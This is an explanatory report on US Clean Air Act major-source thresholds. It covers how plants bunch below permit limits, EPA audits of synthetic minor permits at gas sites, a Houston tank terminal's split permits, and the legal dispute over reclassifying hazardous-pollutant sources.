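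A plant can reduce its potential to emit (PTE) by producing less or by giving up some output to pollution control. Plants differ in productivity, and as in the example of the $90,000 permit, some owners keep their plants at the major-source threshold, while those with the largest plants pay the fixed cost.

The researchers fitted this model to the distribution of PTE and estimated that the smallest plant to choose major status has a PTE of 123.6 tons, with a standard error of 1.6. Under this model, no owner would deliberately choose a PTE between 100 and 124 tons, so the researchers treat the plants in that range as random noise.

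The 124 tons is this plant's size after it has responded to the higher pollution price, so it understates how far the threshold's effect extends. The plant's original size can be calculated from two other estimates. In the fitted distribution, the number of plants above a given PTE is proportional to PTE raised to the power −0.517, so it drops by 30% each time PTE doubles. Beyond the gap, there are 13% fewer plants of any given size than the curve from below the line would predict. In the model, the higher price causes this shortage by making every major source smaller than it would have been. To reduce the counts by 13%, the price must reduce each major source's PTE by about 24%.

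The table applies that reduction to three plants.

| PTE with no threshold (tons) | PTE as a major source (tons) | Owner's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 106 | Stay at 100 |
| 163 | 124 | Either |
| 200 | 152 | Become a major source |

As a major source, the first plant would have a PTE only 6 tons above the 100-ton line, and its owner would still have to pay the fixed cost. The second plant is the one at the 124-ton estimate. The model therefore implies that the threshold holds down plants that would otherwise have had a PTE of up to 163 tons, a reduction of 63 tons for the largest. The plants held at the line would otherwise have averaged about 128 tons, so the average reduction is about 28 tons.

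The same estimates give the size of the cluster, on a scale that is arbitrary but the same for both figures:

- plants held at the line: 100^−0.517 − 0.867 × 123.6^−0.517 = 0.0206;
- plants that would be between 90 and 100 tons anyway: 90^−0.517 − 100^−0.517 = 0.0052.

The first is about four times the second, so if the model is right, most of the plants just under the line are there because of the line.

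The noise term makes this less convincing. It has a standard deviation of about 7.6%, so about two-thirds of plants aiming for 100 tons would end up between 93 and 108, and half would end up above the line. Such noise would make sense for actual emissions, which a plant can control only roughly, but PTE is a figure in a permit, and an owner who asks for a limit of 95 or 99 tons gets exactly that. Real synthetic minor sources should therefore cluster entirely below the line. Plants recorded at 103 tons are probably there for some other reason, such as errors in the records or because their owners didn't know they could ask for a limit.

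### What a ton seems to cost

The slides give preliminary pollution prices but no dollar figure for the fixed cost. The researchers calculated the prices from the average manufacturer, which has 38 employees earning $52,915 each.

| Pollutant | Average emissions (tons a year) | Price per ton |
|---|---|---|
| Particles | 8 | $2,961 |
| Volatile organic compounds | 13 | $1,822 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 65 | $364 |

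Multiplying each price by the average emissions gives about $23,700 in all three rows, or 1.2% of the wage bill. The model assumes that plants spend a fixed amount on pollution for every dollar they spend on wages, so the three prices differ only because average emissions do, and they do not depend on the bunching. The bunching is evidence of how much more a ton costs a major source than a minor one. Under the model's formulas, that difference is at most about 32%. The summary at the front of the slides lists the price for volatile organic compounds as $1,000 with a question mark, so the researchers evidently had not settled on that figure.

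Colorado bills companies for the hours its staff spend on permits, which shows part of the fixed cost. Staff spent an average of 131 hours on each Title V permit action and 21.6 hours on each construction permit, according to the Colorado Air Quality Control Commission's 2024–25 annual report. At the state's 2019 rate of $95.56 an hour, those averages come to about $12,500 and $2,100. Companies also spend money on consultants, monitoring and record-keeping, probably much more than they pay the state.

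Ozaltun and colleagues plan to use the model to compare the present system with five alternatives. One would treat every plant as minor, and another would treat every plant as major. A third would charge all plants the same pollution price, set to keep total potential emissions unchanged. The last two would keep a threshold, with one choosing the best level for the threshold and the other the best level for the fixed cost. These comparisons bear on Kaplow's question of whether an exemption leaves the public worse off. As of September 2025, the Census Bureau's data centre had not yet released the results, which draw on confidential census records.

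### Smaller plants, cleaner plants or lower limits

The conclusion that large plants shrink depends on the model's assumption that PTE is a fixed multiple of actual emissions, which means an owner can lower PTE only by polluting less. A synthetic minor permit can lower PTE without reducing actual emissions. The owner of the twenty diesel generators could cut the site's PTE from 150 tons a year to 90 and still emit 9.

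The researchers recognised that owners might manipulate a plant's potential to emit (PTE), though they considered this hard to do, and they compared PTE with actual emissions from state inventories. Actual emissions stay at roughly 18 to 22% of what permits allow throughout the range within 20 tons of the line.

That ratio is evidence against one simple version of the paper explanation. Suppose a plant with a PTE of 128 tons emits a fifth of that, or 26 tons, and its owner accepts a 99-ton limit without changing anything else. The plant now emits 26% of what its permit allows. If most plants just below the line had got there this way, their average ratio would be well above 22%.

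But the owners most likely to accept a limit are those who least need their plants' full capacity. The generators emit 6% of their PTE before the permit and 10% after it. Lightly used plants like these would lower the average ratio just below the line, while the lower PTE in their permits would raise it, and the two effects could cancel out. The low ratio also weakens the claim that plants shrink. A plant that emits 26 tons has little need to cut production or install a filter to meet a 99-ton limit, unless it expects an exceptional year or plans to grow.

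Other changes on paper have nothing to do with the threshold. For example, a 2019 amendment in the researchers' data removed synthetic rubber equipment that had already shut down from a permit for ExxonMobil's chemical plant in Baton Rouge. Such a change lowers a plant's permitted emissions some time after its actual emissions have fallen.

The inventories are not a fully independent check either, because much of their data comes from the companies. In Colorado, which is not one of the nine states, each company reports its actual emissions on a form that is valid for five years unless the equipment changes. According to EPA's *Title V Permitting Program Review* (2020), the state uses those figures to charge major sources $28.63 for each ton of most common pollutants, which gives them a small reason to report less.

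Even a perfect emissions ratio could not distinguish plants that shrank from plants that cleaned up, since both changes lower PTE and actual emissions together. Telling them apart requires data on output and pollution-control spending, because a plant that installed controls should show higher spending at the same output. Ozaltun and colleagues have matched their permits to census records of both but had not reported that comparison by September 2025. It would also help to separate synthetic minor sources from true minor ones. The slides divide plants only into major and minor, but EPA's compliance database, which supplied the researchers' enforcement records, identifies synthetic minors. If these plants make up most of the cluster, owners get below the major-source line mainly by accepting permit limits, whatever they then do inside the plant.

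### How far the result extends

The nine states are not representative of the country. Illinois supplies 49% of the observations, Louisiana 19% and Kentucky 13%, although the printed shares add up to 109%, so at least one must be wrong. The sample omits large industrial states such as Texas, Ohio and Pennsylvania. It also omits Massachusetts, Michigan and Virginia, where bunching may be weaker because minor permits have sometimes required the same technology as major ones. Plants probably bunch in other states too, because the thresholds are federal, but there is little reason to expect the 124-ton figure to be the same there.

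Another difficulty is that plants grow. In the model, each plant chooses its size once, so the threshold can hold back only plants that would otherwise have been fairly close to it. In reality, a small plant may stop at the line and never become the very large plant it would have been twenty years later. Jysmä, Benzarti and Harju (2026), in *Policy Thresholds as Growth Barriers*, studied the abolition of a payroll tax that applied only to firms above a certain size. They found that the tax had reduced the number of firms above the threshold by 18% and lowered employment and output at affected firms by 10%, whereas standard methods of comparison showed almost no effect.

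A similar barrier could account for part of the 13% shortage of large plants, which the model explains entirely by a higher pollution price. If some of those plants are missing because they never grew past the line, the model overstates the difference in price and leaves out part of the harm. Researchers could test this by following individual plants through the three decades of permit data.

### When the line moved in Denver

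A change in the threshold is the best test of whether a cluster is a response to the law. Around Denver, the threshold for the two pollutants that form ozone fell twice. It was 100 tons a year until the end of 2019, when EPA reclassified the area's ozone problem from moderate to serious, which lowered the threshold to 50. In October 2022 EPA reclassified the problem as severe, and the threshold fell to 25.

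In 2019, state officials told EPA that the first change would bring "a substantial increase in Title V permits", mostly for oil and gas sites. They were responsible for 218 Title V permits at the time. In April 2022, when the threshold had been 50 tons for more than two years, The Colorado Sun (2022) reported that officials expected the second change to add 473 major sources, for a total of 730. Those figures imply that there were about 257 major sources at that point.

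The increase from 218 to 257 is small given that the threshold had halved, which fits the idea that many owners of plants between 50 and 100 tons accepted lower limits. The evidence is weak, though, because the first figure counts permits and the second counts sources, some plants may have closed, and the number of plants originally in that range is unknown.

In the Colorado forecast, 473 of the 730 plants above 25 tons (65%) are between 25 and 50 tons, compared with about 30% in the distribution that Ozaltun and colleagues fitted. Bunching under the 50-ton line would produce an excess like that, but so would an industry made up of many small, similar well sites.

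Owners of those 473 sources could get below 25 tons by adding pollution controls, limiting their operating hours or taking other measures, according to Trihydro's *EPA Proposes Severe Ozone Nonattainment Status for the Denver Metro/North Front Range* (2022), a consulting firm's notice to potential clients. The notice said they should complete the permit changes within a year of EPA's decision. Otherwise they would have to apply for a Title V permit in the same period. If they later expanded enough to need review, they would also face the stricter rules for new construction in polluted areas, which would usually require 1.3 tons of reductions elsewhere for each ton they added.

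Colorado had its own reasons to welcome synthetic minor permits. Officials calculated that one engineer could handle about 20 Title V permits, so 473 more would have required about 24 more engineers. The state was issuing only 3% of new Title V permits on time. It was also willing to put a renewal on hold while a plant sought synthetic minor status.

Not all sources stayed minor when the threshold fell. EPA's *Denver Metro North Front Range Area Ozone Planning* (2025), a briefing paper, describes many sources in the area as now major and in the process of getting new permits, but gives no number. In the year to June 2025, Colorado completed 132 Title V permit actions of every kind, including renewals and minor changes. That is far fewer than 473, but the state's delays could explain the difference as easily as owners' decisions to stay minor.

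The second change is more revealing because fewer plants could meet it by changing only their permits. A plant that emits 20 tons a year under a limit of 99 could accept a limit of 49 tons without changing how it runs, and then one of 24, though the last would leave only 4 tons to spare. A plant that emits 30 tons could also meet the first reduction on paper, but it would have to cut its emissions to meet the second. If the cluster moved from just under 100 tons to just under 50 and then to just under 25, and actual emissions fell only at the last step, that would be good evidence of when lower permit limits lead to real reductions.

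The boundaries of the Denver ozone area provide a comparison group for such a study. Part of northern Weld County belongs to the area only under a newer air standard, so the severe classification did not apply there. Under that standard, EPA classed the area as moderate, with a 100-ton threshold, until July 2024, when the classification changed to serious and the threshold fell to 50 tons. Plants on either side of that boundary faced different thresholds in the same years. Chicago may provide another test, since EPA proposed severe classifications for Chicago and Denver in the same month, and about half of the permit data that Ozaltun and colleagues collected comes from Illinois.

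## Permits that proved hard to enforce: gas facilities and a Houston tank terminal

A cluster of plants with limits of 95 or 99 tons benefits their neighbours only if the plants stay under those limits. In late 2019, auditors from EPA's Office of Inspector General began checking whether states wrote synthetic minor permits well enough for anyone to tell if plants were complying. They chose natural gas extraction, which had 2,220 synthetic minor sources that year, more than any other industry and about nine for every major source.

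The auditors picked Colorado and Oklahoma, which together had about 84% of those sources. In each state they randomly selected eight facilities from the SM-80 class, the synthetic minors closest to the major-source threshold. The eight in Colorado were all in the ozone area around Denver. The 16 facilities were a mix of well sites and compressor stations, which keep gas moving through pipelines. The auditors compared each of the 523 limits in the facilities' 30 permits with EPA's guidance on practical enforceability and found problems in 23 of the permits.

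| Fault | Limits affected | Share of 523 |
|---|---|---|
| Too little evidence to support the figure | 96 | 18% |
| Too little monitoring to confirm that pollution controls work as assumed | 55 | 11% |
| No stated method for determining compliance | 26 | 5% |
| Unsuitable time period | 25 | 5% |

If these groups overlap completely, 96 limits were faulty, and if they don't overlap at all, 202 were.

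Some faults were little more than clerical errors. Nine of the 25 unsuitable time periods came from one Colorado permit, whose writer forgot to make the annual limits rolling. Another 14 came from an Oklahoma template that set limits in tons per year without specifying which twelve months to count.

The missing compliance methods, all in Oklahoma, are more serious. Most were for limits on organic vapours from engines, in a permit that required no test for those vapours. When a permit names no method, an operator whose usual calculation shows an engine over its limit can switch to one that gives a lower figure, so the facility complies without emitting any less.

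Of the 96 unsupported limits, 41 relied on emission factors that the auditors could not verify. An emission factor is an assumed amount of pollution for each unit of activity, such as each hour an engine runs. One permit cited only "conservative" factors from the Texas environmental regulator, with no document that a reader could look up.

Both states had fully evaluated all 16 facilities between 2015 and 2020, as EPA asks. More inspections would not have solved these problems, because an inspector can't verify a limit if the permit doesn't provide for the necessary measurements. EPA did not regularly review the permits. Staff in the EPA region that includes Colorado told the auditors that headquarters had directed them to focus on major sources.

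### The 95% assumption

Fifty of the limits were based on the assumption that an enclosed combustor would burn off at least 95% of waste vapours. In 20 cases, involving combustors or other controls, the auditors found no manufacturer's guarantee, test result or other evidence in the file for an assumed efficiency of 95% or more.

One facility in the sample would emit 1,127 tons of organic vapours a year without controls. If a combustor destroys a fraction e of the vapours, the facility emits

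1,127 × (1 − e) tons a year.

| Share destroyed | Emissions (tons a year) |
|---|---|
| 95% | 56 |
| 91.1% | 100 |
| 90% | 113 |
| 60% | 451 |

A combustor that destroys 90% of the vapours releases twice as much as one that destroys 95%. If the destruction rate fell below about 91%, this facility would emit enough to be a major source but would still be permitted as a minor one. The change would not appear in its records if the operator still used 95% to calculate emissions.

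EPA researchers measured the 60% figure on a combustor at one of eight sites in a 2014 study. Early results from a later study by EPA and Wyoming regulators also indicated that combustors could fall far below 95% for unknown periods. Colorado officials, however, told the auditors that companies' own field tests showed combustors achieving 95% most of the time.

Even if that is right, a few exceptions could put a facility near the threshold over it. The auditors calculated the effect at another site, which had four combustors and permitted emissions of 95.05 tons. If one combustor's efficiency dropped from 95% to 60% for about six days, the year's total would reach 100.01 tons. The combustor would have to receive about 14 tons of vapour in those six days and release 5.7 tons of it instead of 0.7. Running at 94.4% instead of 95% for the whole year would have the same effect. The facilities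 that bunch closest to the threshold therefore depend most on the assumed efficiency being accurate.

Most of the permits required operators to check that the combustor's pilot light was burning and to look for smoke. If the light is out, the combustor destroys nothing, and smoke means it is burning the vapours incompletely. Neither check measures how much of the vapour the combustor destroys. Combustor temperature would be a better guide, but many gas sites are remote and unstaffed, with too little electricity to run instruments. Testing a combustor directly can be expensive and unsafe.

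EPA's air office disagreed that regulators lacked the technical information to write better permits. It pointed to its national rules for the industry, which already required an initial test by the owner or manufacturer and checks on the pilot light and smoke. Staff said they would not expect states to demand more than that. The auditors were not persuaded, because pilot light and smoke checks do not show that a combustor is achieving 95% all the time.

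Engine catalysts were easier to monitor. Colorado required regular readings of temperature and other indicators, and emissions tests two or four times a year. Oklahoma relied mainly on quarterly tests, so a failed catalyst there could go unnoticed for weeks.

### Weak proof and actual violations

The auditors read permits but did not measure emissions. Violations of the 55 limits with too little monitoring could go unnoticed, but some or all of those facilities may have complied. The auditors chose Colorado and Oklahoma partly because a 2017 national inventory listed many synthetic minor sources there whose actual emissions might exceed major-source thresholds, but the audit did not establish how many did. Sixteen facilities from one industry are also too few to estimate a national rate of faulty permits.

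The auditors' evidence of actual violations came from wood pellet plants, which process trees into fuel for power stations. In its 2018 report *Dirty Deception*, the Environmental Integrity Project, a nonprofit that brings legal challenges to air permits, examined permits and emissions records for 21 US plants. It found that seven had emitted more than their permits allowed and another four had permits without the necessary pollution controls.

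Most such plants were synthetic minor sources, often with only a blanket limit, such as 249 tons of organic vapours a year against a threshold of 250. The court in the Louisiana-Pacific case had refused to count this kind of limit some thirty years earlier. According to the group, the plants' equipment gave off much more vapour than the states and the industry had expected. EPA staff told the auditors that the industry was new and its emissions were poorly understood. After further testing, Louisiana required two plants to get major source permits.

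One plant in three is a high rate of violation, but it comes from an advocacy group's study of an industry with unusually poor emission estimates, so it is weak evidence about gas wells or backup generators. Company reports can also reveal a bad estimate. The Texas Tribune describes Freeport LNG, a gas export plant on the Texas coast with a minor source permit for 6 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, in an area where the threshold was 25 tons. The plant reported nearly 119 tons of unexpected emissions in 2019, its first year of operation, and 103 tons the next year.

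Estimating how many synthetic minor sources exceed their limits would require testing emissions at a random sample of them, preferably with little warning. The 2021 audit asked EPA to take a more modest step and regularly review a sample of permits.

### What EPA promised

EPA accepted all five of the auditors' recommendations, after they narrowed the one about combustors, and set a date for each.

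| Promise | Original date | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Update guidance on how to support a limit with evidence | October 2023 | December 2025 |
| Find agencies that skip public comment and correct this | December 2023 | December 2025 |
| Adopt an oversight plan and review a first sample of permits | October 2024 | December 2026 |
| Tell states in official guidance what EPA expects | October 2024 | December 2026 |
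| Reconsider combustor monitoring in the national rules | December 2024 | December 2026 |

None of this was complete by 31 May 2025, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Compendium of Open Recommendations* (2025). The office's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) lists the first four recommendations as still incomplete on 31 March 2026, after two had missed their revised dates. It no longer lists the combustor recommendation. Nearly five years after the audit, EPA had therefore issued neither the new guidance nor the oversight plan. In August 2026, EPA's online list of guidance on potential to emit still included the June 1989 document that the agency had promised to update, though an agency may keep an old document on such a list after issuing a new one.

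Without new guidance, states have had to work from scattered documents from the 1980s and 1990s. EPA's 2020 training slides bring much of this material together, but they are not official guidance. Some of EPA's expectations were not in its official guidance. For example, its staff told the auditors that a synthetic minor permit should limit the operating hours of any emergency generator on the site. Colorado left such generators out of its permits unless their potential emissions would take the facility over the threshold.

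The promise about public comment may lose much of its purpose. The auditors found that Oklahoma issued individual synthetic minor permits without inviting comment, which broke federal rules, and EPA staff thought other states might be doing the same. Oklahoma changed its rules in September 2021. EPA's July 2026 proposal would remove the federal requirement to invite comment on construction permits for minor sources, so states that had ignored it would no longer have to change.

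A later audit, from July 2024, examined whether regulators knew which facilities to watch. According to the EPA Office of Inspector General, Texas did not identify its SM-80 sources because no law required it to. The auditors found 18 facilities in the state that appeared to qualify, and Texas had not visited 11 of them between 2017 and 2022. The air quality agency for the Los Angeles region denied that the 109 facilities on its own list were SM-80 sources, and it had not visited 27 of them in six years.

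Texas is also missing from the national figures. EPA's compliance database identified no synthetic minor sources there in 2019, although the state has the country's largest petrochemical industry.

### A tank terminal in three permits

A dispute near Houston was about how much of a site a permit should cover. Intercontinental Terminals Company (ITC), a Japanese company that stores and loads petrochemicals, applied in 2011 to build docks, a railyard, a truck terminal and 22 tanks on the Houston Ship Channel. The threshold for organic vapours was 25 tons a year because Houston had severe ozone pollution, and ITC asked for a limit of 24.9 tons.

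*‘Major’ Problem in Texas*, which Inside Climate News and The Texas Tribune co-published in December 2023, uses state records to reconstruct what followed. When the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality issued the permit in 2012, its engineer wrote that "the site will ultimately be major". The first stage would stay below 25 tons so that the site counted as minor for the time being.

In 2014 ITC applied to add 19 tanks at the same site that would emit another 24.9 tons, and asked the state to treat them as a separate minor source. The two stages totaled 49.8 tons, about twice the threshold. Jesse Lovegren, the state's reviewer, objected in a nine-page memo that the two projects were hard to see as separate and together would need new-source review. EPA's 1990 permitting manual supports his objection. Under the manual, a permit may be a sham if it covers equipment that stays minor on its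 own and the owner soon applies to add more that would make the whole site major.

If the terminal had been classified as a major source, it would have needed the strictest controls. It would also have had to offset its 49.8 tons of emissions with about 65 tons of reductions elsewhere, at the usual ratio of 1.3 to 1.

State officials met ITC's consultant, Shanon DiSorbo, in October 2014. According to the officials' prepared notes, ITC had made avoiding this review its first priority. The notes also included the sentence "It is not our place to guide applicants through loopholes". According to the minutes, DiSorbo told the officials, "You're destroying ITC."

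ITC then reduced the scope of its first permit, withdrew the second application and resubmitted the new tanks as an amendment to the first permit. In 2015 the state approved the tanks as an independent minor source with a limit of 24.9 tons. In reviewing the amendment, Lovegren wrote that ITC had made these changes to resolve the concern about circumvention while still avoiding the stricter review. The reporters could not determine why the changes satisfied the agency.

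Later in 2015 ITC applied for 40 more tanks, and this time it expected to need major source review. But the state had recently asked EPA to reclassify Houston's ozone problem because the air was improving. EPA agreed in November 2016, which raised the threshold to 100 tons. The existing site, at 49.8 tons, was now a minor source, and an expansion of a minor source needs major source review only if it would be major by itself. ITC received its third permit in July 2017 and later had that permit's limit raised to 97.2 tons, which brought the total for its three permits to 147 tons.

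In 2022 EPA again classified Houston's ozone as severe and the threshold returned to 25 tons, but ITC kept its permits. The state renewed the terminal's operating permit that year. In September 2023 Gabriel Clark-Leach, then a lawyer at the Environmental Integrity Project, petitioned EPA, arguing that ITC had divided one major source into a series of minor projects. EPA told the reporters that it expected to respond in early 2024.

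ITC did not respond to the reporters' questions. The state agency declined to discuss particular cases but said the permits it issues comply with all rules. In 2017 Lovegren found no sign that ITC had improperly avoided review. Lovegren left the next year to work for DiSorbo's firm. The move does not show that the permit decisions were improper, though it invites suspicion.

The case for circumvention is strongest for the second permit, because state staff argued it at the time and the engineer's note from 2012 shows that they expected the site to grow. The case is weaker for the third permit, which followed the rule for expanding a minor source under the threshold then in force. The reporters did not find that the terminal had exceeded any of its limits, so better monitoring of the kind the auditors wanted in Colorado and Oklahoma would not have changed the outcome.

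Researchers who count permits could also mistake divided sites for plants that shrank. In a list of permits, the terminal would appear as two sources at 24.9 tons and one at 97.2, each just below the threshold that applied to it. A list of sites would show it once, at 147 tons, well above the threshold.

The same state agency refused three times to let the pipeline company Enbridge divide a terminal near Corpus Christi into separate oil and gas sites, then agreed after the company's consultant sent it a law firm's memo. Enbridge said it was following federal and state rules. Inside Climate News compiled ten recent cases in which critics or federal officials accused Texas of treating major sources as minor. The state issues thousands of permits a year, and these cases became known because someone objected, so they do not show how common the practice is.

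One of the ten involved an existing major source that became minor. The roofing company GAF was renewing the major source permit for its shingle factory in Dallas when, in August 2022, EPA sent the state 16 pages of objections. GAF gave up that permit and applied for a minor one instead, reducing its permitted sulphur dioxide from about 129 tons a year to about 80. It did this partly by retiring a production line, which it said was a response to neighbours' concerns. According to the state's own review, the line had not run since 2017.

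## Whether a major source of hazardous air pollutants may become a minor one

GAF's Dallas factory gave up major status under the rules for common pollutants such as sulphur dioxide. Hazardous air pollutants, which include benzene and mercury, are on a separate list with its own rules. For more than 22 years, EPA did not let a plant give up major status for these pollutants after the first deadline for meeting a major source standard. The agency dropped that policy in 2018, and environmental groups and several states have taken the dispute to the D.C. Circuit.

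A plant can fall below the major-source threshold by complying with the rules for major sources. Major status begins at 10 tons a year of one pollutant or 25 tons combined, and it subjects a plant to a standard based on the "maximum achievable control technology". For existing plants, that standard can usually be no weaker than the average of the best-performing 12% in the industry. The equipment installed to meet it often brings emissions below 10 tons. If the plant then becomes a minor source, also called an area source, the standard no longer applies.

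EPA can base the weaker standards for area sources on "generally available" technology, which means typical performance in an industry, according to EPA's *Review of Final Rule Reclassification of Major Sources as Area Sources* (2024). EPA must check whether the emissions remaining under a major source standard still endanger health, but it does not have to do this for area sources under the weaker standards.

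### A plant cut from 40 tons to 2

Suppose a plant would emit 40 tons of one solvent a year without controls. The major source standard requires its owner to install an incinerator that destroys 95% of the vapour, which cuts emissions to 2 tons a year. The owner then accepts an enforceable limit of 9.9 tons a year, and the plant becomes an area source. If no other rule applies, it can legally emit almost five times as much as before. The incinerator then needs to destroy only about 75% of the vapour, so the owner can save fuel by running it less.

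Better-controlled plants could increase their emissions even more. One that emits half a ton could emit almost twenty times as much and stay under 10 tons. EPA acknowledged in 2023 that increases of that size were possible, according to comments that the Environmental Defense Fund (2023) filed with five other groups.

A different plant might still emit 12 tons after installing the required controls. Its owner gains nothing under these rules by cutting further if major status is permanent, but if the plant can become a minor source, a cut of 2.1 tons is enough to avoid the standard. The change in policy therefore lowers emissions at the second plant by 2.1 tons and may raise them at the first by 7.9, so it would take nearly four plants like the second to offset one like the first.

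Plants can approach this threshold from above or below. In the earlier cases, firms came down to the threshold or stopped growing when they reached it. Here, a plant far below the threshold may also increase its emissions towards it once the stricter standard that kept them low no longer applies. A cluster of plants with limits of 9.9 tons could include some that had cut their pollution and others that had increased it.

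### Three decades of reversals

| From | Could a plant leave major status after its first compliance deadline? |
|---|---|
| May 1995 | No |
| January 2018 | Yes, under a guidance memorandum |
| January 2021 | Yes, under a regulation |
| September 2024 | Yes, but standards that EPA relied on to control seven pollutants would still apply |
| June 2025 | Yes, without that restriction |

EPA set out the first policy, known as "once in, always in", in a memorandum. According to Illinois Lawyer Now's *EPA Returns to Prior Approach to Major Source Reclassification*, the agency acknowledged that the Clean Air Act set no deadline for leaving major status. It still concluded that plants should not escape a standard after the compliance date by lowering their potential to emit, partly because it wanted the reductions to last. In 2007, EPA proposed replacing the policy, but it never finished the rule.

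In January 2018 William Wehrum, then head of EPA's air office, withdrew the policy as contrary to the Act. He argued in a memorandum that the Act placed no "temporal limitations" on deciding whether a source was major. EPA's *Reclassification of Major Sources as Area Sources Under Section 112* (2020) made that reading a regulation. A plant must meet the major source standard until its reclassification takes effect, and again immediately if it returns to major status. It must notify EPA of either change, and it remains liable for earlier violations.

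The 2020 rule also removed the word "federally" from "federally enforceable" in the programme's definition of potential to emit, 25 years after the D.C. Circuit had faulted that requirement. A limit that only a state can enforce is now enough, provided it is enforceable in practice. EPA had proposed criteria for judging whether a limit was effective but postponed a decision on them, so plants could start leaving major status before the agency had settled what their limits must contain.

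In September 2023, under the Biden administration, EPA proposed to let plants reclassify only if their emissions would not rise above what the major source standard had allowed. The final rule, issued a year later, was much narrower, covering only seven pollutants that persist in the environment and build up in living things, including mercury, polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs) and the most toxic dioxin. Congress had required EPA to ensure that sources of at least 90% of each pollutant's emissions were subject to major source standards or equivalent health-based ones. EPA concluded that plants subject to the standards it had used to meet this requirement must keep following them even if they became area sources. The restriction applied only to plants that reclassified after 10 September 2024.

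A threshold in tons is a poor test for such pollutants. In earlier comments with four other groups, Environmental Defense Fund (2019) pointed out that the industry with the sixth-highest mercury emissions released only about 3.1 tons a year in total. No plant in that industry could reach 10 tons of mercury. A plant would be a major source because of its other pollutants, and if those fell below the threshold, it could escape the mercury standard too.

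The 2024 restriction lasted nine months. In May 2025 Congress passed a resolution against it under the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress cancel recent regulations, and President Trump signed the resolution on 20 June. The Act also bars an agency from reissuing a cancelled rule in substantially the same form unless Congress authorises it. EPA's *Congressional Review Act Revocation of 2024 Review of Final Rule*, published on 2 January 2026, removed the cancelled text from the regulations and restored the 2020 wording.

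### A trigger or a continuing test

Environmental groups challenged the 2020 rule in court on 15 January 2021, before it took effect (case 21-1024), and a coalition of states did the same four days later (case 21-1034). The D.C. Circuit paused the litigation in 2022 while EPA reconsidered the rule. In November 2025 the court asked for the environmental groups' opening brief by 23 January 2026 (Inside EPA, *D.C. Circuit sets schedule in air toxics reclassification case*, 2025). The court moved the questions about potential to emit into another case, 25-1259, which is on hold.

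Industry groups filed a brief supporting EPA on 17 April 2026. The court had not decided the main cases by 1 June, when *Reclassification of Major Sources Under Section 112 of the Clean Air Act* (Wright, 2026) summarised that brief. In a further case, Sierra Club argues that EPA can no longer claim to meet the 90% duty now that Congress has cancelled the 2024 rule. The court has put that case on hold until it decides 21-1024. *Once In Always In Guidance for Major Sources*, a timeline from Harvard Law School's environmental and energy law programme (EELP), lists these steps up to February 2026.

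The legal dispute is about whether a plant that reaches the 10-ton threshold is subject to the standard permanently or only while it remains at or above the threshold. EPA relies on the Act's definitions, which define a "new" source by the date construction began but mention no date for a "major" source. Industry groups call the old policy a time limit that appears nowhere in the statute.

The environmental groups reply that a definition does not determine when EPA should apply it. They rely on the order of steps in the Act, under which EPA lists industries, sets technology standards and then reviews the remaining risk to health. EPA has treated that last review as a one-time event, so if a plant later becomes an area source and emits more, nobody has to repeat it.

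They also note that the standards must require the "maximum degree of reduction" achievable, including a complete ban on emissions where possible. A standard can't achieve that reduction at a plant that avoids it by staying at 9.9 tons. Their argument from another provision is weaker. The Act lets plants that cut emissions by 90% early postpone compliance for six years, and the groups argue that no plant would bother if it could escape the standard by getting below the threshold. But a plant that emits 500 tons would still emit 50 after a 90% cut, so it would still be a major source and its owner would have good reason to want the extra time.

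EPA objects that if a plant's status depended on its size when the standard was issued, a small plant that later grew past 10 tons would escape the standard. The groups answer that the Act forbids a plant to violate a standard once that standard applies to it, whenever that happens. Under their reading, a plant can become major at any time but cannot stop being major after the compliance deadline.

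### What the plants that left have done

Before issuing the 2020 rule, EPA examined permits and other information from 69 plants that had reclassified since January 2018. At 68 of them, the operating permit still required the methods the plant had used to meet the major source standard. The other plant would not keep using those methods, and EPA concluded that its emissions might rise.

This is the closest evidence to an observed effect, but it comes from permits, not from measurements of emissions before and after reclassification. It supports the claim that most sources that reclassified early had to keep their controls, but it doesn't establish how well they ran them. The industry brief, as Wright summarises it, goes further and attributes to EPA a finding that companies that reclassified did not increase their emissions.

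One plant in 69 is 1.4%, but if the 69 were a random sample, the true share free to emit more could be as high as about 8%. The sample was not random, because these plants were the first to become minor sources, and they did so under a memorandum that a later administration could withdraw. An owner who dismantled an incinerator in 2019 might have had to buy another in 2021. Plants that switched after the policy became a regulation had less reason to keep their pollution controls as a precaution.

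EPA based its other estimates on a model covering 72 industry categories. It found that 65 would be unaffected or would not increase their emissions, but that some plants in the other seven might. Of the facilities EPA could analyse, about 3.1% could emit more if they chose to reclassify and their permits let them turn down adjustable controls. EPA also found possible reductions at plants that would cut their emissions to get below the threshold.

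The modeled increase totaled 919 to 1,258 tons a year, according to Harvard EELP, the equivalent of 116 to 159 plants each going from 2 tons to 9.9, as in the example. The environmental groups call EPA's analysis "extraordinarily conservative". In their 2023 comments, they projected that hundreds of plants could increase their emissions, and that the long-term total would be much higher as plants adjusted or neglected their controls and switched to dirtier materials. That is also a forecast, and it depends on how many owners would use the freedom the rule gives them.

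The number of plants leaving a standard does not reliably predict how much pollution will rise. The groups' 2019 comments drew on an EPA analysis in which 113 of 144 aerospace plants would no longer be subject to major source standards. All 113 could leave those standards without increasing their emissions if their permits kept the old controls or their owners had already switched to cleaner coatings.

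By September 2023 many more plants had reclassified from major to minor sources. Environmental Defense Fund and the other groups mapped EPA's draft list and found nearly 80 plants in census tracts that the federal government classed as disadvantaged, and nearly 70 more in neighbouring tracts. Those tracts alone accounted for almost 150 plants, more than twice as many as EPA had reviewed in 2020. The list covered 46 kinds of source, including 23 wood furniture factories, 16 power generating units and 10 chemical plants. EPA knew the list was incomplete because some plants had reclassified without filing the required electronic notice.

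Repeating the permit review for these later plants would show whether 68 out of 69 was typical. A stronger study would compare plants' measured emissions before and after reclassification with those of similar plants that stayed major. This would be hard, because reclassification can release a plant from some of the monitoring and reporting that would supply the data. Small slips would matter here, as they did at the gas sites. The 40-ton plant, operating at its new limit, would be major again if its incinerator's efficiency fell from 75.25% to 75%.

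### The reason to cut below the line

Industry's practical argument is that permanent major status discourages further emission cuts. The argument is strongest for a plant that removes the source of its pollution. Suppose a furniture factory replaces its solvent-based coatings with ones that contain almost no hazardous pollutants. Under "once in, always in", it would have to keep meeting the standard, including its record-keeping and reporting requirements, even though the standard was designed for plants that still used the solvents. A competitor that made the same change before the compliance deadline would be exempt. The old policy therefore gave owners a strong reason to cut emissions before the deadline but much less reason afterwards.

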